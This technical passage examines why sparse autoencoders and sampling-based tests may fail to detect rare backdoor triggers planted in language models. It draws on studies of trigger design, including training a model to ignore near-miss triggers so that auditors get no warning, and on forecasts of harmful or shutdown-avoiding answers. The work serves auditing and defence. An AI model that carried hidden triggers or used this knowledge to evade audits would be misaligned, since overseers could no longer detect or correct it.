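Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained an SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary and found that many of them were combinations of simpler ones. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures", and the parts resembled latents in smaller SAEs. A small dictionary with no Einstein latent could therefore partly represent Einstein by combining the latents it has.

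But combinations of a smaller dictionary's latents don't recover everything a larger one learns. Leask and colleagues also added individual latents from larger SAEs for GPT-2 Small to smaller ones. Latents unlike any existing one tended to improve the reconstruction, so they must have carried information that the smaller dictionary's combinations had missed. Latents that closely resembled existing ones tended to worsen it, because the SAE now represented the same thing twice.

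A trigger can be rare even when it is made of ordinary words. Suppose a model misbehaves only when "copper", "Thursday" and "umbrella" all appear in the same prompt. Each word is common enough to have a latent in a large dictionary, but the three very rarely appear together. What the dictionary reveals depends on how the model detects the combination.

The model might represent "all three words are present" as a separate feature with its own direction, and this feature is as rare as the trigger. The latents for the three words can't reconstruct it unless its direction overlaps with theirs, so it mostly ends up in the reconstruction error. The dictionary then shows the three words but lacks the signal that switches the behavior on.

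Alternatively, the activation might contain only the three separate words, with a later layer combining them. The three latents could then reconstruct the activation perfectly, and a latent for the combination would reduce only the sparsity penalty, by replacing three active latents with one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each color and shape, while a larger one may use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one has to fire at a time. A latent for "blue square" is worthwhile if blue squares are common. For a combination found on one token in 10 million, almost any other use of the latent would reduce the loss more.

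Even when the three latents together hold all the information, an auditor may not notice it. A person can recognize what "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" describe together, but "copper", "Thursday" and "umbrella" look like three harmless labels. A dictionary with 12 million alive latents has about 72 trillion possible pairs and nearly 300 billion billion possible sets of three. Most of these never occur in text, but a single token with 300 active latents still contains about 4.5 million sets of three.

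An auditor could search for groups of latents automatically. Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that fire together more or less often than their separate firing rates would suggest, and recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias without labels. But estimating how often latents fire together requires enough examples, and a combination found on one token in 10 million would provide very few. The trigger's rarity would again be the obstacle, even though each of its words has a latent.

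The reply is stronger when the trigger is unusual. Some SAEs could detect the Gaperon phrases without having been trained on them, perhaps partly because the phrases were strings of odd, Latin-looking words that could activate a latent for strange or foreign text. A trigger made of three everyday words would activate such a latent much less.

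## How training speed depends on frequency, and how far better training helps

A dictionary can have room for a rare feature and still fail to learn it. Training corrects a latent's direction only on tokens where the latent fires, so a latent for a rare feature gets few corrections. Unlike the limit on the number of latents, this problem depends on how researchers train the SAE, and better training can partly fix it.

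### Learning one feature by gradient descent

Suppose a feature with direction d* is present on a fraction p of tokens, always at strength 1, and nothing else in the activation overlaps with it. Suppose also that one latent already fires with value 1 exactly when the feature is present. Training should move this latent's current direction, d, to d*.

On a token with the feature, half the squared reconstruction error is ½‖d − d*‖² (the half only simplifies the algebra). On every other token the latent is off, so d makes no difference. The average loss per token is therefore

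L = (p/2)‖d − d*‖²

The gradient of this loss, which is the direction in which it rises fastest, is p(d − d*). Gradient descent repeatedly moves d a small way in the opposite direction. With a learning rate η, one step changes the error to

d_new − d* = (1 − ηp)(d_old − d*)

After S steps, the remaining error is about e^(−ηpS) times the original, so shrinking it tenfold takes about 2.3/(ηp) steps.

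If η is 0.1, a feature present on one token in ten needs about 230 steps, and a trigger present on one token in 10 million needs about 230 million steps. If each step averages over a batch of 4,096 tokens, the trigger needs about 940 billion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as the widest Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on.

The number of occurrences is about 94,000 in both cases, which somewhat supports Templeton and colleagues' assumption that a concept needs a fixed number of occurrences, k. The 94,000 figure means little by itself because it depends on the learning rate and batch size.

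A higher learning rate would speed everything up, but if ηp is greater than 2, each step overshoots and the error grows. The most common features reach this limit first, so they cap the learning rate for all the others.

The calculation also underestimates how long the rare feature takes to learn, because it assumes a latent that already fires in the right places. At the start of training no latent does this, and the encoder has to learn which tokens contain the feature from the same few examples.

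### What Adam and natural gradients change

Vafaii and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a dictionary of K latents. They held the latents' values on one batch fixed and worked out how quickly the dictionary's directions approach the best ones for that batch. If the most common latent occurs R times as often as the rarest, the slowest part of the error takes at least R times as long to shrink as the fastest part under ordinary gradient descent. If the frequency of the ith latent is proportional to 1/i^α, R equals K^α.

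Many SAE researchers use Adam, an optimizer that divides the update to each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Once a latent's direction is nearly right, its gradient is mostly noise from the rest of the activation, and the typical size of this noise is proportional to √p. The useful part of the gradient is proportional to p, so after Adam divides by the noise, the useful part of the update is proportional to √p. If Adam's scaling is fixed at its expected value, the slowest direction takes at least K^(α/2) times as long as the fastest.

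A natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the model's predictions about the data, rather than by how far the weights move. For the isolated feature, this means dividing the gradient by the feature's frequency p, so the frequency cancels and every direction learns at the same speed. The cancellation is exact only if the method's assumed firing rates for single latents and pairs match those in the batch. If the assumed and actual rates agree to within 10%, the error still shrinks at 90% or more of the ideal rate.

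The table shows the results for K = 16,384 and α = 1, assuming the fastest direction needs 1,000 steps with batches of 4,096 tokens.

| Optimizer | Slowest direction compared with fastest | Tokens for the slowest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | at least 16,384 times as long | at least 67 billion |
| Adam with frozen scaling | at least 128 times as long | at least 524 million |
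| Matched natural gradient | equally long | 4.1 million |

With 12 million latents, about as many as are alive in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, the ratio for Adam would be at least about 3,500.

So k may not be fixed. Under Adam, the number of steps grows roughly as 1/√p, so a feature that is 100 times rarer needs ten times as much text but a tenth as many occurrences. Reaching concepts ten times rarer might then take ten times as many latents and about three times as much text. That would be about 30 times the computation, compared with 100 times if k were fixed.

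These results may not hold for very rare triggers. At its usual settings, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps, while a trigger found on one token in 10 million appears about once in 2,400 steps. Adam's scaling would change a great deal between occurrences, so treating it as fixed is a poor approximation. The natural-gradient theorem requires every latent to be at least slightly active in the batch, but about 99.96% of batches would not contain the trigger, and no optimizer can learn the trigger's direction from those batches.

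There is also a statistical limit. Suppose that each activation is the sum of 300 unrelated features of equal strength, and that an SAE somehow knows which tokens contain the trigger. It could estimate the trigger's direction by averaging the activations on those tokens and subtracting the average for all text. The other 299 features gradually cancel out, and after n occurrences the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true direction is about

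1/√(1 + 299/n)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Reaching 0.8 takes about 530 occurrences. An SAE that already accounts for most of the other features would need fewer, and one that has to learn which tokens matter would need more.

This estimate is rough, but it helps narrow down k, which the Gemma Scope training budgets put at no more than about 15,000. A one-in-10-million trigger occurs roughly 1,600 times in 16 billion tokens, which is probably enough to learn from. If a dictionary doesn't learn the trigger, the cause is more likely to be too few latents or slow training.

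### Tests on artificial data

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers test SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a large benchmark of this kind. Each activation has 768 numbers and contains about 34 of 16,384 features. Some features tend to appear together, and some can appear only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The most common feature is present in about 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Training uses 200 million activations, so even the rarest feature occurs about 100,000 times.

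The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models also have far fewer latents than there are features to learn. At least three-quarters of the features therefore can't have a latent of their own. The benchmark's main scores are averages over latents, so these missing features don't lower them directly. Even so, no SAE exceeded an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the features its latents matched best. Simple supervised classifiers, which learn from labeled examples, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

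Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute part of the shortfall to latents that blend several features, which lowers the reconstruction error when there are fewer latents than features. A rare feature without its own latent can therefore still slightly change the latent of a common feature, but this would be of little use to an auditor.

The benchmark also shows how much the 1/N rule depends on the mix of frequencies. Frequencies in the benchmark fall off much more slowly than under Zipf's law, so thousands of fairly common features compete for the same 4,096 latents. The rule would still give every feature a better than even chance of a latent, because it sets the frequency floor at about one in 4,100, which is below the frequency of the rarest feature.

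Vafaii and colleagues removed the shortage by training SAEs with 16,384 latents, one for each feature. They compared existing designs with their own method, BeFOND, which has no encoder. For each input, BeFOND starts with a low probability that each latent is on and revises these probabilities over many rounds. Latents with overlapping directions compete, so once one accounts for part of the activation, there is less evidence that the others are on. BeFOND then updates the dictionary with a natural gradient.

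The table gives the average F1 for the rarest quarter of the features and for the other three-quarters. The second average is calculated from the published averages for the rarest quarter and for all features.

| Method | F1, rarest quarter | F1, other features | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 0.37 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 0.59 | 5,159 |
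| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 0.52 | 0.68 | 149 |
| Repeated inference with Adam | 0.73 | 0.89 | 570 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.82 | 0.77 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | 0.98 | fewer than 1 |

Gemma Scope uses the JumpReLU design. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latent activations across a whole batch, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time, removing what each explains before picking the next.

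Several popular designs missed most of the rarest quarter of features even with enough latents and at least about 100,000 examples of every feature, so the training method must be responsible for much of the failure. Every method except Matching Pursuit did worse on the rarest quarter than on the rest, as expected from the learning-speed argument, but the gap was small for BeFOND. In a comparison by fifths of the frequency range, BeFOND also found more features and detected them more accurately in every fifth.

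It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the natural gradient. The nearest comparison is repeated inference with Adam, which also revises the latents' values over many rounds. It scored 0.73 on the rarest quarter, against BeFOND's 0.95. In another experiment, Vafaii and colleagues varied whether inference and learning used natural or ordinary gradients. The version that used natural gradients for both reached 0.28 on the rarest quarter after 1,000 updates. The two versions that used ordinary gradients for learning were still below 0.28 after 100,000 updates.

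But they tuned each version separately, so the versions differ in more than the type of gradient. Competition between latents also matters. In a narrower dictionary with heavily overlapping features, it raised the average similarity between learned and true directions from 0.28 to 0.69.

After those 1,000 updates, BeFOND had trained on about 2 million samples, in which the benchmark's rarest feature occurs about 1,000 times. This is some evidence that a good method can begin to learn a feature from around 1,000 examples. But a trigger found on one token in 10 million is 5,000 times rarer than that feature and would occur only about 20 times in all 200 million samples.

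*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* covers rarer features and helps separate the effect of frequency from other problems. Each of its artificial activations has 100 numbers and combines about 20 of 3,200 possible features. In one version of the data, each feature appears in one sample in 160. In the other, frequencies range from about one in 16 to one in 316,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and were set to use about 20 per sample, matching the data.

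A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each sample, recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. When the frequencies varied, the same design recovered 43% of the features, almost all of them among the more common ones, so the variation in frequency probably caused the drop. If the recovered features were exactly the most common 43%, the cutoff would be at about one sample in 1,100.

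The other three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features when frequencies varied, and these too were the most common ones. But they also did badly when all features were equally common, with BatchTopK finding just 3 of the 3,200, so their low scores are weak evidence about rarity. They may have done badly because so many features overlap heavily in only 100 dimensions. TopK's stricter limit may handle this overlap better.

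### What a small training budget can and cannot match

BeFOND also needed only about 6 million training tokens to match Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on 8 billion, at detecting known concepts. For that test, Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries with 524,288 latents on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. After 50 million tokens, BeFOND scored 0.789, compared with 0.774 for Gemma Scope.

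The test, called probing, measures how well a dictionary detects common concepts, so a dictionary can score well without having any latents for rare ones. It consists of 113 classification tasks. For each task, a simple classifier can use only one latent, selected with labeled examples, and the score is the average accuracy.

Other methods also achieve most of BeFOND's reduction in training text. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same 50 million tokens had probing accuracies of 0.773 and 0.774, about the same as Gemma Scope, which was trained on 160 times as much text. Probing accuracy evidently stops improving early in training with all these methods. When the classifier could use five latents instead of one, BeFOND's lead over Gemma Scope shrank to less than one percentage point.

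A good probing score doesn't prove that an SAE has found real features, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested SAEs in which some parts were random and fixed, or could move only slightly during training. The best of these came close to fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.87 against 0.90 on automated labeling. A dictionary whose directions stay near their random starting points is unlikely to contain a latent for a rare trigger, yet it would score almost as well on these tests as a trained one.

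BeFOND needs less data than BatchTopK but more computation per token. Vafaii and colleagues found that it took about 12 to 14 times as long to train on the same number of tokens. With 524,288 latents and eight H200 GPUs, BeFOND took about 990 seconds per million tokens and BatchTopK took about 70. For common concepts, BeFOND can make up for this because it needs so few tokens. But if a trigger occurs once in 10 million tokens, training with any method has to cover about a billion tokens to include it 100 times. At these speeds, that would take about 11 days with BeFOND and about 20 hours with BatchTopK.

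In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each SAE with one of the same design trained on 500 million. They tested reconstruction by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how well the model still predicted text. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK and ReLU SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came within about a percentage point of those trained on 500 million on this test. Probing accuracy for BatchTopK did not differ significantly between 5 million and 500 million tokens.

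The dictionaries themselves were much less alike. Ghosh and colleagues paired the latents of each SAE trained on fewer tokens one to one with those of the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, once by encoder weights and once by dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

| Model and SAE design | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
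|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

So an SAE can reconstruct activations almost as well as a fully trained one while most of its latents are still quite different. We would expect this if training learned the common features quickly, which account for most of the error, and the rest much more slowly. But these percentages are averages over all latents, so they don't show whether common latents settle before rare ones.

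These percentages are also hard to interpret for other reasons. SAEs differ even when only the random starting point changes, so 100% may not be a realistic target. A shared starting point, on the other hand, could raise the percentages. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be a strange coincidence unless the two runs began from the same random weights. If they did, some of the latents may match because they hardly changed during training.

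Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that training used each selected activation only once. These two statements are hard to reconcile, so it isn't clear whether the larger budgets helped by providing more varied data or more updates.

Auditors should be wary of SAEs that score well on benchmarks after little training. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens can look nearly finished by most measures, even though its training data probably didn't include a trigger that occurs once in 10 million tokens.

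### Changing the data or the loss

Researchers can also make rare features more frequent in the data, most simply by training an SAE on text from one domain. Suppose a trigger appears once in 10 million tokens of general text, but only in legal contracts, which make up 1% of that text. In a collection of contracts, it would appear once in 100,000 tokens. Ordinary gradient descent would then need a hundredth as many tokens to learn it, and Adam perhaps a tenth. The trigger would also rank higher in the competition for latents, because concepts from cooking or sport would be absent.

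The clinical SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* left less error on clinical text than Gemma Scope did, which suggests that specialization works for ordinary concepts in a domain. For a hidden trigger, an auditor has to guess the right domain, which is easier than guessing the phrase, and could train SAEs on several domains. But a trigger unrelated to any domain would be no more common in one domain's text than in another's. Someone who already knows the trigger can add it to the SAE's training text as often as they like, as in experiments on models with planted triggers.

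Another option is to leave the text alone and give some tokens more weight in the loss. If the tokens that contain a feature count w times as much, its average gradient grows from p(d − d*) to wp(d − d*), as though the feature were w times as common. A large w causes two problems. A token carries many features, so the extra weight speeds up every latent that fires on it, including the common ones. Also, if one token in a batch of 4,096 has a weight of 10,000 while the rest have a weight of 1, that token supplies about 71% of the batch's total weight, and its peculiarities would outweigh everything else in the batch. A natural gradient partly avoids both problems because it rescales the updates for each latent rather than each token.

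The auditor would also need a way to choose which tokens to emphasize without knowing the trigger. Reconstruction error could guide the choice because a missing feature adds to it, but the increase may be small. If an activation contains 300 equally strong features and the SAE leaves 35% of the variation unexplained, one more missing feature increases the error by only about 1%. Weighting by error would help mainly with triggers that produce unusually strong activations.

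Ghosh and colleagues tested a related idea, choosing training activations for their variety. Their method, farthest-point sampling, repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. If a trigger produces unusual activations, this should keep far more of them than random sampling, which keeps only 1% of all activations at the smallest budget. At that budget, the activations chosen for Gemma 2 2B were unusual, with an average length 29% greater than normal. SAEs trained on them reconstructed text somewhat worse, but automated labels described their latents better in 79% of comparisons. None of the benchmarks isolates rare features, so the method could plausibly help with them, but nobody has shown that it does. It would probably do little for a trigger made of everyday words.

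Reviving dead latents is better supported by evidence. One remedy adds a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Another, called resampling, periodically resets dead latents and points them toward the remaining reconstruction error. A third ensures that each latent activates at least once in every batch.

In the artificial data with 16,384 features, Vafaii and colleagues also tested training recipes that made more use of these remedies:

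| SAE design | F1, rarest quarter: original | F1, rarest quarter: revised | Dead latents: original | Dead latents: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 0.73 | 8,092 | 367 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1,672 | 504 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 0.85 | 5,159 | 495 |

These are large gains for designs that researchers already use, and they don't require a natural gradient. The revised recipes also changed the learning-rate schedule and the target number of latents that fire per sample, so revival may not explain all of the improvement. For Matryoshka, the target rose from 20 to 35, close to the true average of 34. The ReLU SAE in the earlier comparison had only 149 dead latents but scored just 0.52 on the rarest quarter, so keeping latents alive isn't enough by itself.

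The same remedies could make a very rare trigger harder to learn. The revised JumpReLU recipe treats a latent as inactive if it hasn't fired for 1,000 updates, or about a million samples. That is a sensible limit when the rarest feature appears once in 2,000 samples. But if a latent had correctly learned a trigger found on one token in 10 million, it would have about a 90% chance of not firing in any given million tokens, and resampling would probably erase what it had learned. To keep the chance of wrongly treating it as inactive below 1% at each check, the window would have to cover about 46 million tokens. Requiring every latent to fire in each batch causes a similar problem, because the trigger's latent would have to fire on unrelated text in nearly every batch.

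## How many tests it takes to see a rare behavior

A dictionary needs many examples of a trigger before it learns a latent for it, but a tester may need to see the behavior only once. The effort of testing is the number of inputs it takes to see the behavior for the first time. For random inputs, a short calculation gives this number.

### Testing on random inputs

Suppose each test has probability s of showing the tester a behavior that they recognize, and that the tests are independent. All n tests miss with probability (1 − s)^n, so the chance of at least one sighting is

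1 − (1 − s)^n

When s is small, (1 − s)^n is close to e^(−sn), which falls to 5% when sn reaches about 3. A 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once therefore requires about 3/s tests. A 50% chance requires about 0.7/s, and a 99% chance about 4.6/s.

By the same formula, a tester who runs n tests without seeing the behavior can conclude with 95% confidence that s is no higher than about 3/n, because a higher s would produce at least one sighting in n tests at least 95% of the time. A thousand clean tests therefore still allow an s of 0.3%. At that rate, a model that answers a million similar queries a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. The bound applies only to inputs like the ones tested, so it doesn't cover someone who knows the trigger and types it in.

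If the behavior appears only when the trigger does, s is the product of three probabilities:

s = t × e × r

Here t is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, e is the response rate and r is the judge hit rate. Any of the three can dominate the cost:

| Situation | t | e | r | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Rare trigger, unreliable response | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 3 million |
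| Rare trigger, behavior that is hard to spot | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 300,000 |
| Trigger in every input, very unreliable response | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 300,000 |

A trigger phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens has a t of about 1 in 10,000 if each input is 1,000 tokens long and the model responds to the phrase wherever it appears. The tester then needs 30,000 tests. If the phrase works only at the very end of a prompt, each input has just one place for it, so t falls to 1 in 10 million and the tester needs 30 million tests.

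### Unreliable responses and unreliable judges

A behavior with a low response rate is easy to miss when each input is tested only once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Each request is like an input that already contains the trigger, so only e and r matter. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

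Judge errors could explain part of this increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would have at least one false hit after 10,000 samples each. The real error rate may be much lower, since most of the answers were probably refusals, which are easy to judge.

The number of tests needed also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the chance was 19% for one rewording of that question.

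So a tester with a fixed budget should usually try new inputs rather than repeat old ones. This holds even when wording makes no difference. Suppose t is 1 in 10,000, e is 1 in 100 and the judge is perfect. Three million outputs give a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once if each comes from a different input, but only about 85% if they come from 30,000 inputs sampled 100 times each. The expected number of sightings is the same, but in the second case they are concentrated on the few inputs that contain the trigger.

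Extra tests help less when the judge doesn't recognize the behavior as suspicious. The formula is based on the judge's misses being independent, but such a judge may miss the behavior every time. An auditor looking for dangerous advice could read hundreds of answers with a slight political slant and flag none of them. In that case r is zero, and the auditor won't detect the slant however many tests they run.

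A judge that flags outputs more readily raises r but also produces more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one ordinary output in 1,000, 30,000 tests for the rare trigger in the first row of the table would give about 30 false alarms and three real sightings. Rerunning the flagged inputs will eliminate most chance errors, but not ordinary quirks that the model shows consistently.

### Forecasting from queries that have not failed yet

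A test that records only whether the behavior appeared doesn't show how likely it was. Two queries may both produce harmless answers even if the chance of a harmful one is one in a hundred for the first and one in a trillion for the second. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences in probability to predict failures in sets of queries much larger than the one they test.

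They call the chance that an output to a given query shows the behavior the query's elicitation probability, p. If a tester draws one output for each of n queries, the chance of at least one occurrence is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This reduces to the plain sampling formula when all the probabilities are equal. In practice they vary enormously, and a few queries often account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the highest values of p.

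They first convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To predict the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

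ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

The corresponding probability is pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)), which serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries.

This implies that ln pₙ shrinks toward zero by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that p is 10⁻⁸ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters, so the forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000. For the worst in 100,000, it is about 1 in 2,400. A tester could make both forecasts from 1,000 queries, even though probably none of them produced the behavior.

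The main experiment covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers measured how likely four Claude models were to answer with a specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the query-set sizes they tried.

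The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

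The method also worked outside requests for dangerous information. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and forecast how likely the worst one was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one about avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had raised the probability of a misaligned answer above 0.5.

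How much testing this saves depends on how the tester measures p. The probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute to calculate from the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, but it excludes every other wording of the same information. Counting all harmful answers requires repeated sampling. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 outputs per query. At 100 outputs each, 900 queries require 90,000 outputs, as many as testing 90,000 queries once each. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that repeated sampling takes more compute and suggest dropping unpromising queries early or using more efficient estimates of p.

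### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the related problem of low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model produces a certain output on a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when that output is too rare to find by sampling. They studied small models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token was the model's top choice for the next token. The inputs were random strings of several kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or English words.

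The true probabilities of the outputs ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and input type, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. Plain sampling would need about 3 billion calls for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion output at least once.

Wu and Hilton tried two approaches. One was importance sampling, in which the researcher draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the output more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. To find a good distribution, they used the model's gradients, which show roughly how swapping one token for another would change the target token's score.

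Activation extrapolation can estimate how often a model produces a rare output without finding an input that produces it. The researcher records activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would fall in the region where the target token has the highest logit. In one version, Wu and Hilton split each activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. They then combined every part with every remainder, so 65,536 samples gave about 4.3 billion combinations. This estimate is correct only if the two parts vary independently.

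Importance sampling did better overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But before scoring a method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an auditor facing a new model would not have those probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu compared the methods on the same problems without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest outputs, so its estimate was zero. Recombining activations avoided zero estimates but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs.

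Their own method breaks one very rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with a large set of artificial activations that resemble real ones and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It discards the low scorers, replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeats the process with a higher cutoff. Multiplying the fractions that survive each round gives the probability. If half survive each time, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion.

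This method was less biased than recombining activations, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method was better depended on the penalty for underestimates. Some of the activations it generates may not correspond to any possible text. The tests also covered only the same tiny models, and the values treated as true were themselves imprecise at the bottom of the range, where a probability of 10⁻⁹ was based on about four occurrences.

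Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to larger models and complete answers. For a fixed query, they added a vector to the model's activations that made harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Such estimates could provide the values of p required for Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

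Many of these techniques use the model's internals. The simplest forecasts need only the probabilities of output tokens, but Wu and Hilton used gradients and activations, and Angell and colleagues needed the model's weights to alter its activations. So behavioral testing overlaps with methods that examine a model's workings, such as SAEs. A tester with only a chat window can't use most of these techniques.

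The estimators also need a target. Wu and Hilton specified a token, and Angell and colleagues specified harmfulness, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination. An auditor looking for an unknown behavior can estimate rates for broad categories like these, but may not think to include the category that covers it.

### When near-misses give no warning

Forecasts and importance sampling both rely on near-misses, inputs that make the behavior somewhat more likely without producing it. A trigger that works only as an exact phrase may have no near-misses. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts on planted triggers, so the following argument rests on reasoning rather than experiment.

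In the earlier example, where the worst of 1,000 queries has a p of 10⁻⁶, suppose the model also has a planted trigger that appears in one query in 10,000 and raises p to 0.99. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 queries contains it. If none does, the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be about 1 in 2,400, although around ten of them would contain the trigger and almost certainly set off the behavior. The straight-line fit assumes that the highest test scores belong to the same smooth tail as later scores, but the scores of triggered queries form a separate group far above it.

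Importance sampling has a similar weakness, which Wu and Hilton acknowledge. If inputs that produce the behavior are hard to find, the method will probably return zero. A search that changes one token at a time needs some sign that it is getting closer, and an exact-match trigger may give none until the last token is in place. Activation extrapolation might avoid this problem, but because it extrapolates from ordinary activations, it could also miss a trigger that produces a pattern never found in them.

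Many planted triggers are less exact than their designers intended. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever the prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They also tested random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the behavior about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while fragments set off Phi-4-mini less easily. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

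A random search needs far fewer tests if part of the trigger is enough to cause the behavior. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings, so hitting one exact string with 95% probability would take about 10²³ tests. If each of the five tokens alone triggers the behavior half the time, testing single tokens at random would take about 38,000 tests to trigger it with the same probability.

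But a developer can train a model to ignore near-misses. One trigger in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) is four short nonsense words, and the training data included negative examples so that the model would respond only to all four in the right order. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this kind of training against their method.

Even when near-misses don't change the output, they may change the activations. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to copy a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the suspect model's response to it. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

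Two of the suspect models had exact-match triggers, a fixed string at the end of the prompt that made the model comply with harmful requests. With the trigger present, the difference between the models was about 65 and 95 standard deviations above its level on ordinary prompts. Near-misses, which did not set off the behavior, still raised it by about 8 and 6 standard deviations. But in two of the four models that the researchers built themselves, near-misses scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts.

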